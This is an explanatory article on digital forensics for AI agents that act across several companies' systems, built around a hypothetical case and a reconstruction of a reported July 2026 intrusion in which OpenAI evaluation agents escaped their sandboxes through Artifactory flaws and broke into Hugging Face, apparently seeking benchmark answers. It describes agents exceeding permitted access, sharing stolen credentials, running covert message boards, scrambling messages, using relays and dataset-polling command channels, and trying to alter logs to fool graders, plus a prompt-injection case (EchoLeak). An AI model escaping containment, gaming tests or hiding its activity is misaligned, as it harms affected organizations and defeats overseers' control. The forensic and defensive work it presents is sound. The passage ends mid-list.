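# Reconstructing what an autonomous AI agent did across several organizations' systems

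## What has to be reconstructed, and who holds the records

An AI agent is a language model called in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, do research and answer customers, and much of that work uses computers they don't own. An agent may run on one company's servers, run commands on a second company's machines and fetch data from a third. Each company logs only its own part. When an agent does damage or reaches data it had no permission to read, investigators have to join those partial logs into one account.

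For decades, investigators have used digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers, to reconstruct what human intruders and malicious programs did. They have barely begun to do this for agents. Gruber and Hilgert's *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is, they believe, the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, the open-source program OpenClaw. The best documented case involving more than one company is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

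### Once round the loop

The model only turns text into more text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest. It passes text to the model, carries out the model's requests and usually writes the log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and includes enough of the raw data to show where each record comes from.

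The cycle starts with an instruction. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness adds this request to a longer text containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools, the permissions in force and the current folder. It sends everything to the model provider, the company that serves the model. The provider's server adds its own system message, so the harness's copy of the prompt is already slightly incomplete.

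The model returns two items. The first is a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working out what to do. Codex receives a short readable summary of it and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The second item is a request to print the README. The harness runs the command and stores the output under the same call number as the request, so that a reader can match them. The request and its result together make up a tool call. Other tool calls query a service or use another program. The harness then sends the whole history back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no request. A single instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls.

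The transcript is the full ordered record of one such run: instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Who has a copy depends on the agent's design. Codex resends the history with each request, partly so that OpenAI doesn't have to store anything for customers who have opted out of data retention. For those customers, the only transcript may be the one held by the operator, the person or organization that runs the agent. Even that copy can be incomplete, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed, partly encrypted version. An investigator can't recover the original items unless the harness saved them elsewhere.

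Where the harness keeps the log also matters. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service whose engineers at first put the log, the harness and the sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the agent's commands run) in one container. If the container failed, the log was lost, and from outside a harness bug looked the same as a dropped network packet. The engineers then moved the log out, and the harness now writes each event to storage that survives a crash of the harness or the sandbox. They also moved passwords and access tokens into a separate vault. When the agent calls certain outside services, a proxy fetches the credential and the harness never handles it. This is good security practice, but unless somebody also keeps the proxy's records, the transcript may not show which credential the agent's call used, which is the detail the other company's log is most likely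 to contain.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that "a whole run can be reconstructed from its session at any point", where the session is the log of model calls, tool calls and results. That fairly describes the agent's side of a run, but it leaves out whatever happened on other organizations' systems.

### Three companies and one run

In a hypothetical case, a purchasing manager at company A tells an agent to find out how quickly A's suppliers deliver. The harness runs on A's servers, and A also serves the model. The agent's commands run in a sandbox that A rents from company B. Somebody at company C, one of the suppliers, has left a working access key for C's cloud storage in a public file, and the agent finds it while searching the web. The agent writes a short script that uses the key to download C's order table, calculates the average delivery time and prints only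 that number. The harness copies the number into the transcript. An hour later, B deletes the sandbox, as it does with every sandbox its customers have finished using.

Here, A is both the operator and the model provider. If a separate firm serves the model, a fourth company holds part of the record. B is an intermediary, whose systems the agent passed through or used for storage on the way to another organization. C is the affected organization, whose systems or data the agent harmed or reached without permission. All three have some telemetry, which means any record a system emits about its own activity.

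| | Has a record of | Has no record of |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | The manager's instruction, the reasoning trace, the script with the key in it, the printed average | How many requests the script made; the rows it downloaded |
| **B** | A's customer account, the sandbox's start and end, the time and size of its connections to C's storage | The task; the key; the contents of the encrypted traffic |
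| **C** | The time of each request, the key and the account behind it, B's network address, the name of the table | A's name; the agent's involvement; the purpose |
| **None of them** | | The exact rows copied, once B has deleted the sandbox and C has updated its table; the computation inside the model that led it to use the key |

C's row follows a real log format. Assume that C keeps its data with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and has switched on logging for reads of individual files. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, each entry contains the time the request was completed, the requested action and its parameters, the address the request came from and the client program that sent it. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* adds the type of identity and the credential. But the field for the service's response is empty for requests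 that only read data. C can therefore establish that somebody requested the order table, but has to work out from other evidence what the reply contained.

Each company's records are misleading on their own. C would suspect the employee whose key was used of logging in from an odd address. B would see a paying customer making an ordinary connection. A would find an agent that finished its task and returned a plausible number. The key links A's transcript to C's log, and the address and times link B's records to C's, but nobody can make those links until the companies compare their records. Real cases can involve more parties. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the July 2026 agents also got into the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another, unnamed service.

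Organizations may need to compare data that neither wants to pass around. Suppose A had saved the downloaded file before B deleted the sandbox, and A and C wanted to check that it was C's order table. Each could compute a cryptographic hash of its copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and always gives the same result for the same file. It is designed to make it infeasible to build a second file with the same hash or to work back from the hash to the contents. Short, guessable data such as a phone number can still be recovered, because anyone can hash all the candidates. If the hashes match, A and C know they hold the same file without either having sent it. The match doesn't show who copied the file or when. If C has edited even one row since the copy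 was made, the hashes will differ completely.

### The questions an account must answer

Investigators of the A-B-C case need to establish what the agent did, in what order, in which run, on whose instruction, why, and with what effect. They also need to mark what they could not establish. The order of the tool calls is easy to get from A's transcript. The order of events inside a call is not recorded there, because the harness logged a single command whether the script sent C one request or five hundred. Identifying the run is harder if A had a hundred agents working that afternoon under one account at B.

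The question "on whose instruction" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action by origin: the user directly ordered it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous order, the agent began it unprompted, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. The download from C probably belongs with the derived actions, because the manager asked for delivery times and never mentioned a key. An OpenClaw agent can also start a subagent and hand it part of the work. In the subagent's transcript, the parent's orders appear under the label "user", as a person's would. An investigator who reads only that file will attribute the model's words to a person. Investigators can avoid this error by following the session numbers back to the parent run.

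To establish an agent's effects, investigators need to check the systems it acted on as well as its transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the booking exists in the airline's database. In the A-B-C case, C holds the equivalent evidence, with some of it at B.

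Some gaps in the record will remain even if everyone cooperates fully. OpenClaw does not permanently store the exact text given to the model at each step. Its memory files and settings may have changed between the incident and the examination, so investigators can only approximate the information the agent acted on.

### What is different about agents

Much of this is familiar from ordinary break-ins, including stolen keys, rented machines and a victim who sees the wrong address. Agents differ in several ways, and the most awkward for investigators is that an agent does not behave the same way each time. An analyst can run a conventional malicious program again in a laboratory and watch what it does. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable under their control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice. The same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and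 sometimes an edit to a text file of recurring tasks. They attribute this to randomness in how the model generates text, small differences in the context the harness assembles, and changing replies from outside services. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied.

A replay can therefore show that an agent could have taken an action, but not that it did. Failing to reproduce the action proves even less. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75 percent chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to bad behavior, so an agent that misbehaved once may not do so again in a replay.

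Agents can also operate at a larger scale than a human intruder, who tends to work from a few machines and to leave habits that an analyst can learn. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. When the company published it, its staff did not yet know which model was behind the events, and they had needed language models of their own to get through the log in hours instead of days. At that speed and scale, many events happen close together in time, and each sandbox disappears soon after its work is done, so its local files may be lost.

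A credential in a log also doesn't identify a single actor. Human criminals share passwords too, but agents can do it at once, within a single operation. In OpenAI's timeline of the July intrusion, one agent passed on 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating over a message board when they should have had no contact with each other. If C's log shows one key in use all weekend, the user could be one run or several hundred.

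Finally, an agent can change course because of text it reads, such as a line on a web page or a message from another agent. Investigators of ordinary software look instead for the file, process or malicious code that started the activity. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's finding that agents sometimes adopted goals from other agents. A security scanner may not flag a message that passes on a goal, and C's log will not contain it.

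### Why the agent's own records matter

Suppose C, with help from B, has traced the download to A. C still does not know why it happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, take their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow an accident back through a chain of causes, and sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** are built into the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding.
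- **Contextual factors** belong to the occasion: how the user framed the task, which tools the agent had, what information it met.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice. The term describes flaws visible in the agent's output and implies no human-like mind.

The groups overlap and usually act together. In the A-B-C case, A's system prompt might have told the agent to use any access it could find. The public file might have presented the key as a demonstration key for anyone to try. A web page might have carried hidden instructions for agents that read it, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the file might have stated plainly that the key was private, and the agent either missed the line or repeated the warning in its reasoning and used the key anyway. C's log could be identical in all of these cases, but the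 repairs would be quite different. A can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas an agent that acknowledges a prohibition and then ignores it may need retraining.

Ezell and colleagues also tabulate which records can help identify which causes. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and log metadata such as timestamps can help with all three groups of causes. Logs from the harness's components can help with system factors. User prompts, outside material the agent read, and everything listed about tools, including their versions, state and errors, can help only with contextual factors. Most of what B and C hold is contextual information of this kind, which can help explain the circumstances but does little to explain the agent. The table is the researchers' judgment, and they have not tested it on a series of investigations. Still, without A's transcript, it is hard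 to see how C could tell whether the agent missed a warning or ignored it. Reasoning traces can mislead, though, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what produced its action.

EchoLeak, a flaw that outside researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant in 2025, shows the limits of analysis without such records. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, with no action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the change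 log for Microsoft's defenses to find out. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not properly judge whether the fix addressed the cause without those records.

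## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was pieced together

Hugging Face and OpenAI both had records of the intrusion, but at first nobody knew that the records belonged together. Hugging Face had a long log of an intruder's commands but did not know who had sent them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and several alerts about their behavior, but did not connect them with a break-in elsewhere until July 20, 2026, a week after the last action in Hugging Face's log.

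By the account both companies now accept, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet, and they could fetch software packages only through an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory software. They exploited flaws in that server to get out, then took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public and used it as a base. The agents had guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the ExploitGym tasks, and they broke in to look for them.

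### What Hugging Face had to work with

Hugging Face published its first account on July 16, three days after the intrusion ended. Its staff already knew that the intruder had got in through a malicious dataset, which made one of the company's processing machines run the intruder's code. They could not identify the operator, and thought the model might be either a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight one without safeguards. They had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

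Hugging Face published the full reconstruction on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary at length. The recovered record runs from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13 (these and all later times are in UTC). A companion replay page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the total as 17,613 actions, which the investigators sorted into about 6,280 clusters. The clusters average fewer than three actions each, so even the condensed version is far too long to read through comfortably.

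The consultancy noze breaks the total down by day in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*: 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. About 44 percent of the actions fell on July 11, a Saturday. The totals for July 10 and July 13 are nearly equal, but the record for July 13 covers only about 14 hours, so the agents were working faster that day, at roughly 80 actions an hour compared with 47 on July 10.

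Much of this record came from outside Hugging Face. The Modal customer's sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's computers, so Hugging Face's own logs could not show which commands the agents ran in the sandbox. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the logs the agents had left there. They matched these with their own platform's logs from the nodes (the machines that process datasets), the pods (the packaged programs running on those machines) and the API (the interface through which outside software makes requests). For example, if a command in the sandbox log requested a dataset preview, the API log would show the request arriving, and the node and pod logs would show what it triggered.

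The agents had also split up, compressed and scrambled many of their messages, and Hugging Face decoded most of them using the open-weight model GLM-5.2. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding revealed. A company that stopped at the plain search would have missed most of the credentials it needed to replace.

The figure of 17,613 is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox's logs and not all the traffic went through the sandbox. OpenAI later said that agents had reached Hugging Face through public web services and the Artifactory server. Requests sent that way would appear in Hugging Face's platform logs, if anywhere, with no matching command on the sandbox.

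Hugging Face was better able to establish the damage. It used network flow logs, which record how much data moved between machines, to rule out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. Published software images and packages still had their expected hashes. The company concluded that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym.

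The reconstruction was more cautious about motive, and its summary presents as an inference the theory that the agent was trying to cheat on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do. That is a reasonable reading of the list of commands, though a human intruder trying to stay unnoticed might leave a similar list.

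Hugging Face had also been slow to put its evidence together. On July 16 it credited the discovery to a language model that sorts security alerts and had connected several of them. But according to noze's summary of the later reconstruction, several security tools had raised signals during the attack, and the alerts did not get the priority they needed and nobody assembled them into one picture in time. Both accounts can be true if the model made the connection late. The company estimated that the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, as quoted in skybrian's forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

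### The alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had warnings well before the July intrusion at Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that in May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another as files on the Artifactory server. Other agents found the notes and replied, and the server became a message board. Around May 26, an internal team noticed the message board and saw agents using the internet without permission, but OpenAI reports no action in response.

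The next warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get at other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have reached that view because ExploitGym tests whether agents can attack software, but the agents were only supposed to attack the targets in their tasks, which did not include Artifactory.

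Late on July 4 the agents' traffic overwhelmed the Artifactory server, which went down. A second alert followed on July 5. This time the responders found an unauthorized user account, along with repositories and plug-ins that the agents had installed, and concluded that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the paths the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

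OpenAI treated the July 5 alert as a sign of a compromised server and rebuilt the server, which came back online at 01:16 on July 6. By 00:06 on July 8, agents had reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board, this time written in folder names. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand on July 5 and 6 that the earlier message board existed or why it mattered, although the June 27 responders had seen it in use. Partial records were therefore already a problem inside one company before any other organization was involved.

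It is less clear what a better reading of the alerts would have prevented. The agents escaped in July through a different flaw from the one they used in June, so stopping one run on June 27 might only have delayed them. OpenAI says only that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

The cleanup also affected the evidence. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. It lists the deletion of the agents' messages among OpenAI's repairs after the July 4 outage. The technical report mentions the preserved storage but not the deletion. OpenAI may well have saved a copy before clearing the live server, which would be the right order. If it had only cleared the server, investigators would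 have lost the best record of what the agents told one another in June.

### The credential match of July 20

OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about the intrusion on July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement. (Willison lists this contact under July 16, probably because the entry also covers the announcement.) OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data, and neither company yet knew that the other held half of the evidence.

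OpenAI uncovered the Hugging Face connection while investigating a later attack on its own infrastructure. At 12:03 on July 19, its monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory. The requests came from agents carrying out the later attack, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model. They had found key material and code that the earlier agents left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Without this attack, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to start investigating.

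From the alert to the match, OpenAI's account runs as follows:

1. Investigators established that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored publicly on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. By analyzing the file, they identified one user account there that the agents had been using to hold stolen data and attack files. The agents had got into the account with credentials that somebody had already leaked.
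2. OpenAI arranged to preserve the publicly accessible files and then remove them.
3. Among the preserved files, responders found Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate them, meaning replace them so that the old ones stop working.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while dealing with its own intrusion.
5. Hugging Face also reported that two other things had turned up in its investigation: the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

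Willison places the surprise at the fourth step, when OpenAI asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. That was the moment of discovery, but the credentials were not the strongest evidence, because agents had collected many Hugging Face credentials from public places, including the 14 found in a public dataset, and anybody else could have done the same. OpenAI does not specify whether the two rotated credentials were leaked ones or ones the agents had stolen from inside Hugging Face, which few others could have had. In its report, OpenAI concludes only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident.

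The fifth step made the case much stronger. A stranger would have had little reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network. The storage account was just as specific, and the agents had used it from July 9 to July 13, the same five days that Hugging Face's record covers. Each of these values is a join key, an item in two parties' records that lets an investigator match their entries. A single key might match by coincidence or through a public leak, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for all of them to match in the same week.

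The order of the work mattered too. If OpenAI had first deleted the files at Organization 1 to limit the harm, as a responder in a hurry might, the credentials in them would have been lost. It is less clear whether the companies could have made the link on July 17, because OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face discovered the hostname. Even if Hugging Face had it by then, a customer asking about its own data would not normally send a list of its internal servers.

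OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. It had concluded from the match that its agents were probably responsible, but it still had to work out which agents, on which models, had done what.

### The two timelines compared

The table shows the main entries for July 9 to July 13 side by side. The Hugging Face column is based on the summaries by noze and Schneier on Security, and the other column is based on OpenAI's technical report. "Root" means full administrative control of a machine, and a "worker" is a program that processes datasets.

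| | Hugging Face's timeline | OpenAI's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| **July 9** | First recovered action at 02:28. Commands run as root on the Modal customer's sandbox from 04:01. | Instructions for taking over the sandbox appear on the message board at 03:32. First command there at 08:30, first confirmed root access at 11:34. First upload to the Organization 1 account at 18:59. |
| **July 10** | Low-volume reconnaissance. | At 09:41 an agent shares 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials. |
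| **July 11** | Root on a node by 19:53, with a presence on eleven nodes. The node joins the company's private network at 21:23. One stolen credential opens several computer clusters at 22:43. | First secrets leak from a worker at 04:38. First command on a worker at 16:07. Agents extract a key to the private network at 20:18 and read an administrator-level credential shortly before midnight. |
| **July 12** | The sandbox joins the private network and reaches 181 devices. | A 731 MB benchmark file arrives in OpenAI's own environment at 17:28. The sandbox joins the private network at 22:59. |
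| **July 13** | Last action at 14:14, after staff cut off network access. | Agents copy source code at 00:50 and take control of OpenAI's Artifactory server again at 08:46. |

Both accounts show the same overall course. OpenAI's list of key events has 34 entries for these five days, with twelve on July 11 and only one on July 10, which resembles the rise and fall in Hugging Face's counts. OpenAI's staff chose the entries for their importance, so the number of entries is only a rough guide to activity. The time from the first leaked secrets to Hugging Face's last recorded action is a little under two and a half days, in line with Hugging Face's estimate. Some individual entries also fit together. For example, OpenAI lists the agents extracting the private-network key at 20:18, and Hugging Face lists a captured node joining that network 65 minutes later.

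This agreement would be stronger evidence if the companies had worked separately. OpenAI wrote its timeline after Hugging Face had published its own, and the two had been cooperating since July 20. OpenAI (2026) reported on July 29 that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it check its understanding of the models' actions in both companies' networks. Some of OpenAI's times for events inside Hugging Face may therefore come from Hugging Face. The disagreements between the timelines are mildly reassuring, because simple copying would have produced fewer.

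The largest disagreement about timing concerns the Modal customer's sandbox. Hugging Face's time for the agents' first root command there is 04:01, as reported by noze and in Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI puts the first command of any kind at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34, seven and a half hours after Hugging Face's time. The earlier time is probably right because Hugging Face took it from logs on the sandbox itself. OpenAI's own timeline also shows that complete instructions for taking over the sandbox were circulating by 03:32, so presumably some agent had already tried them. OpenAI may have dated the first such command it could find in its own records. Any reconstruction has this limitation, since another organization's logs may show an earlier event.

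The companies also describe the access gained on the night of July 11 differently. Hugging Face found that one stolen credential, which a configuration mistake had made far too powerful, gave administrator rights over several clusters of computers. OpenAI says the agents read such a credential about an hour later and gained administrator-equivalent but read-only access to one cluster, then the ability to create programs in others early on July 12. The accounts may differ because Hugging Face could look up everything the credential allowed, while OpenAI could look up what its agents had done with it. Hugging Face's version is safer to use for deciding what to repair.

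Other differences may be due to definitions. noze mentions eleven nodes, whereas OpenAI counts 41 workers on which agents ran code. Both numbers can be correct, because one node can host several workers. According to noze, Hugging Face reviewed its source code and found no unauthorized branches or changes. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change to it, which triggered an automated test, and that the proposal was then closed and its branch deleted. noze also mentions the proposal. A review of the repositories as they stood afterwards would find nothing wrong, because the traces would be in the history of deleted branches and the testing system's logs.

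Many events appear in only one timeline because only one company could see them. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on July 9, but the agents had been on the internet since July 8. Hugging Face could not see the message board, where its production credentials appeared 26 minutes after they first leaked, or the benchmark file arriving at OpenAI. OpenAI would not have known about the configuration mistake, or about the network records that ruled out bulk copying, unless Hugging Face had told it.

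Neither company could tell from Hugging Face's evidence how many agents were involved. Hugging Face refers throughout to "the agent", which was reasonable because the commands reached it through one shared sandbox and with shared credentials. OpenAI's transcripts show separate evaluation runs copying one another's techniques. On July 11, for instance, one agent worked out how to make a Hugging Face worker disclose its files, and agents in other runs then reproduced the method. In Hugging Face's logs, this could look like one persistent intruder repeating itself. OpenAI also found agents trying to alter their own message logs to fool the test's automatic graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

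### Confirmation from Modal and JFrog

Two other companies have confirmed parts of the story. Willison (2026) quotes Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, who told Reuters that a Modal customer had published an endpoint (a web address that accepts requests from software) that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes. Bubna said the rogue agent had used this endpoint but had not breached Modal's platform or the isolation between its customers. OpenAI reports the same and also quotes Modal.

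So a third organization agrees that the launchpad existed and that the agent used it. Modal's assurance about its own platform is harder to check from outside, although nothing in either timeline contradicts it. The accounts of the endpoint are slightly inconsistent. Bubna and OpenAI both say it required no authentication, but OpenAI's event list also describes agents sharing an API key for the same customer's program, and Willison mentions a weak key. Perhaps the program had more than one way in, or a key that it never really checked. Knowing which would help the customer decide whether to replace a key or add authentication.

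OpenAI's first disclosure described the route out of its network but did not name the product involved. JFrog then confirmed that it was its own product, Artifactory, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes for a new version that list eight flaws. OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce the problems and test the repairs. A flaw that its manufacturer can reproduce is certainly real, so the escape is plausible. The evidence that agents exploited Artifactory on particular days still comes only from OpenAI, because the server ran inside OpenAI's network.

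There is no such confirmation from Organization 1. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected Organization 1 beyond the one user account. But OpenAI has not named the company, so readers cannot compare that finding with any statement from the company, even though the account was one of the values that linked the two investigations.

### How the public account changed

Between July 16 and August 26 the public story went through several revisions, most of them because a new party opened its records.

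On July 16 the operator and model behind the intrusion were unknown, and Hugging Face was still checking whether customer or partner data had been affected. On July 21 the operator was identified as OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the incident involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful public model, and a more capable unreleased model. The July 27 reconstruction gave the number of actions and narrowed the affected customer content to five datasets. As noze pointed out, this was still the account of one of the two parties and had no independent forensic confirmation.

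Until early August, the account began with an escape in July. OpenAI's Black Hat talk moved the start back two months by adding the notes from May, the June compromise of Artifactory and the outage of July 4. The technical report moves the start back again, to April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to the Artifactory server. It also describes agents using leaked Hugging Face credentials on May 26, during unrelated research work, to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. But an investigator at Hugging Face who searched only the July logs would have missed it and taken July 9 for the agents' first appearance.

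The description of the models also changed. The July wording did not indicate how the work had been divided between them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, attributed the activity mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report, OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never meant to release it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One repeated an existing attack on a different Hugging Face worker and got some temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems rejected its attempts to go further. Another took a credential from the message board and read ten rows of a protected dataset. Hugging Face's logs could not have supported this attribution, because requests from the two models look much alike.

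The number of agents was the last major element to change, and it is the least settled. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, counted roughly 1,200 communicating agents. OpenAI set the date range for their work, June 26 to July 13, and they concentrated on the last week. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, written by a group of outsiders using only public traces, put the number that attacked Hugging Face at 700. An agent could read the message board without attacking anyone, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

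## Matching events between organizations: identifiers, clocks and order

The credentials, hostname and storage account that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared on July 20 showed that they were probably investigating the same incident. The companies still had to match the lines in one company's log to those in the other's, which investigators call log correlation. An incident with thousands of recorded actions requires thousands of these matches, usually based on less distinctive evidence than the name of an internal server.

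### Join keys from strong to weak

A good join key is rare, so that unrelated events seldom share it, and it stays the same as the activity passes from one company's systems to another's. A request number that two companies both log is close to ideal, because it belongs to a single request. Time is the weakest key, because a busy service handles many requests in any given second. The usual keys run in roughly this order:

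| Join key | What a match suggests | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request or trace number | Both entries describe the same request or chain of requests | A relay makes a fresh request with a new number, or the receiving company discards numbers from outside |
| Credential | Somebody used the same secret in both places | Many runs share it, or its owner replaces it partway through |
| File hash | Both companies hold the same bytes | A relay encrypts, splits or converts the file |
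| Account name | Somebody acted under the same account | Several runs use the account, or one run gets a new token and changes accounts |
| Network address | The traffic left through the same machine or gateway | A relay substitutes its own address, or many customers share one |
| Timing | The events happened close together | A relay adds a delay, or the log has too many events at that moment |

The ranking of identifiers by strength of evidence isn't fixed. A publicly posted credential is weaker evidence than an address that one machine has used all year. A matching hash is no evidence of a link if the file is empty, because all empty files have the same hash.

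A relay, which is a machine or service that passes on traffic for somebody else, can make several matching keys fail at once. OpenAI describes an example from the July intrusion. An agent used a public web-testing service to build a very long web address that contained a small page with a program in it. It then gave the address to a website that takes screenshots of other pages. That website's browser opened the page and ran the program, which requested data from Hugging Face and wrote the reply onto the page. The agent received the screenshot and read the reply from it.

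Hugging Face's log of such a request would contain the screenshot service's address and browser. OpenAI's records would contain a request to a different company and an image whose hash matched nothing at Hugging Face. But the Hugging Face credential got through unchanged, because Hugging Face would have refused the request without it. Credentials are useful join keys because a relay can hide almost everything about the sender but usually has to deliver something the destination will accept.

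The agents also controlled some of Hugging Face's machines without connecting to them. They put commands in a public dataset, and a script on each captured machine checked the dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the results there. An investigator looking for a network connection between the agents and those machines would have found none, and would have needed to search for the dataset's name instead.

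A file hash can link requests even when the service and the route change. In the separate activity of May 26, agents requested the same file from two Hugging Face datasets by its content identifier, a value calculated from the file's contents. The first use of a newly built relay, about an hour later, was an agent's Google search for that identifier. The original file's hash would not have matched the uploads of a private 16 MB archive that agents took in July, because they encrypted it and split it into five parts before uploading it. An investigator would have to reassemble and decrypt those parts to match them with the original.

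Hashes are also more reliable than names. OpenAI found that one of its agents had tricked the Artifactory server into storing the agents' own software image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any program then downloaded the image. If one had, the switch would have shown up in a log of hashes but not in a log of image names.

Shared addresses are a more ordinary problem. In the A-B-C case, B might send the traffic of several hundred customers through a single gateway. C's log would then show the same address for A's agent and all the other customers. B may be able to tell them apart by the port number the gateway assigns to each connection, but only if B and C both logged it and their clocks agree closely. B may also give the sandbox's address to another customer after deleting the sandbox, so an address without an accurate time can point to the wrong customer.

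Events are also harder to match when credentials change. Many services issue tokens, temporary credentials that stop working after a set time. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for trading one token for another, includes an example of a token that lasts 60 seconds. An agent that worked for an hour with such tokens could leave 60 different values in the other company's log. A new token need not contain anything that identifies the old one, so investigators may need the records of the server that issued both. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials that OpenAI found on July 20 despite having already replaced them, so it had evidently kept some record of the old values. If a company deletes all trace of a compromised credential when replacing it, investigators can no longer use that credential as a join key.

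### How a trace number travels

Software companies already use distributed tracing to follow one request through many programs. It attaches one number to the request at the start, and every program that handles the work is supposed to keep that number. Request numbers that programs assign themselves are less useful for this because, as the monitoring company Middleware explains, services often generate new ones and don't pass them on.

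W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the main standards body for the web, defines how to carry the number between products from different makers. It goes in a header, one of the lines of information that accompany a web request. The header's name is traceparent, and one of the standard's examples has this value:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

It has four fields, separated by hyphens:

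- The version is `00`, the only one the 2021 standard defines.
- The trace-id is the next 32 characters. It identifies the whole chain of requests and should be unique across the world, preferably because the software chose it at random.
- The parent-id is the next 16 characters. It identifies the particular request that the sender is making, and it changes at each step.
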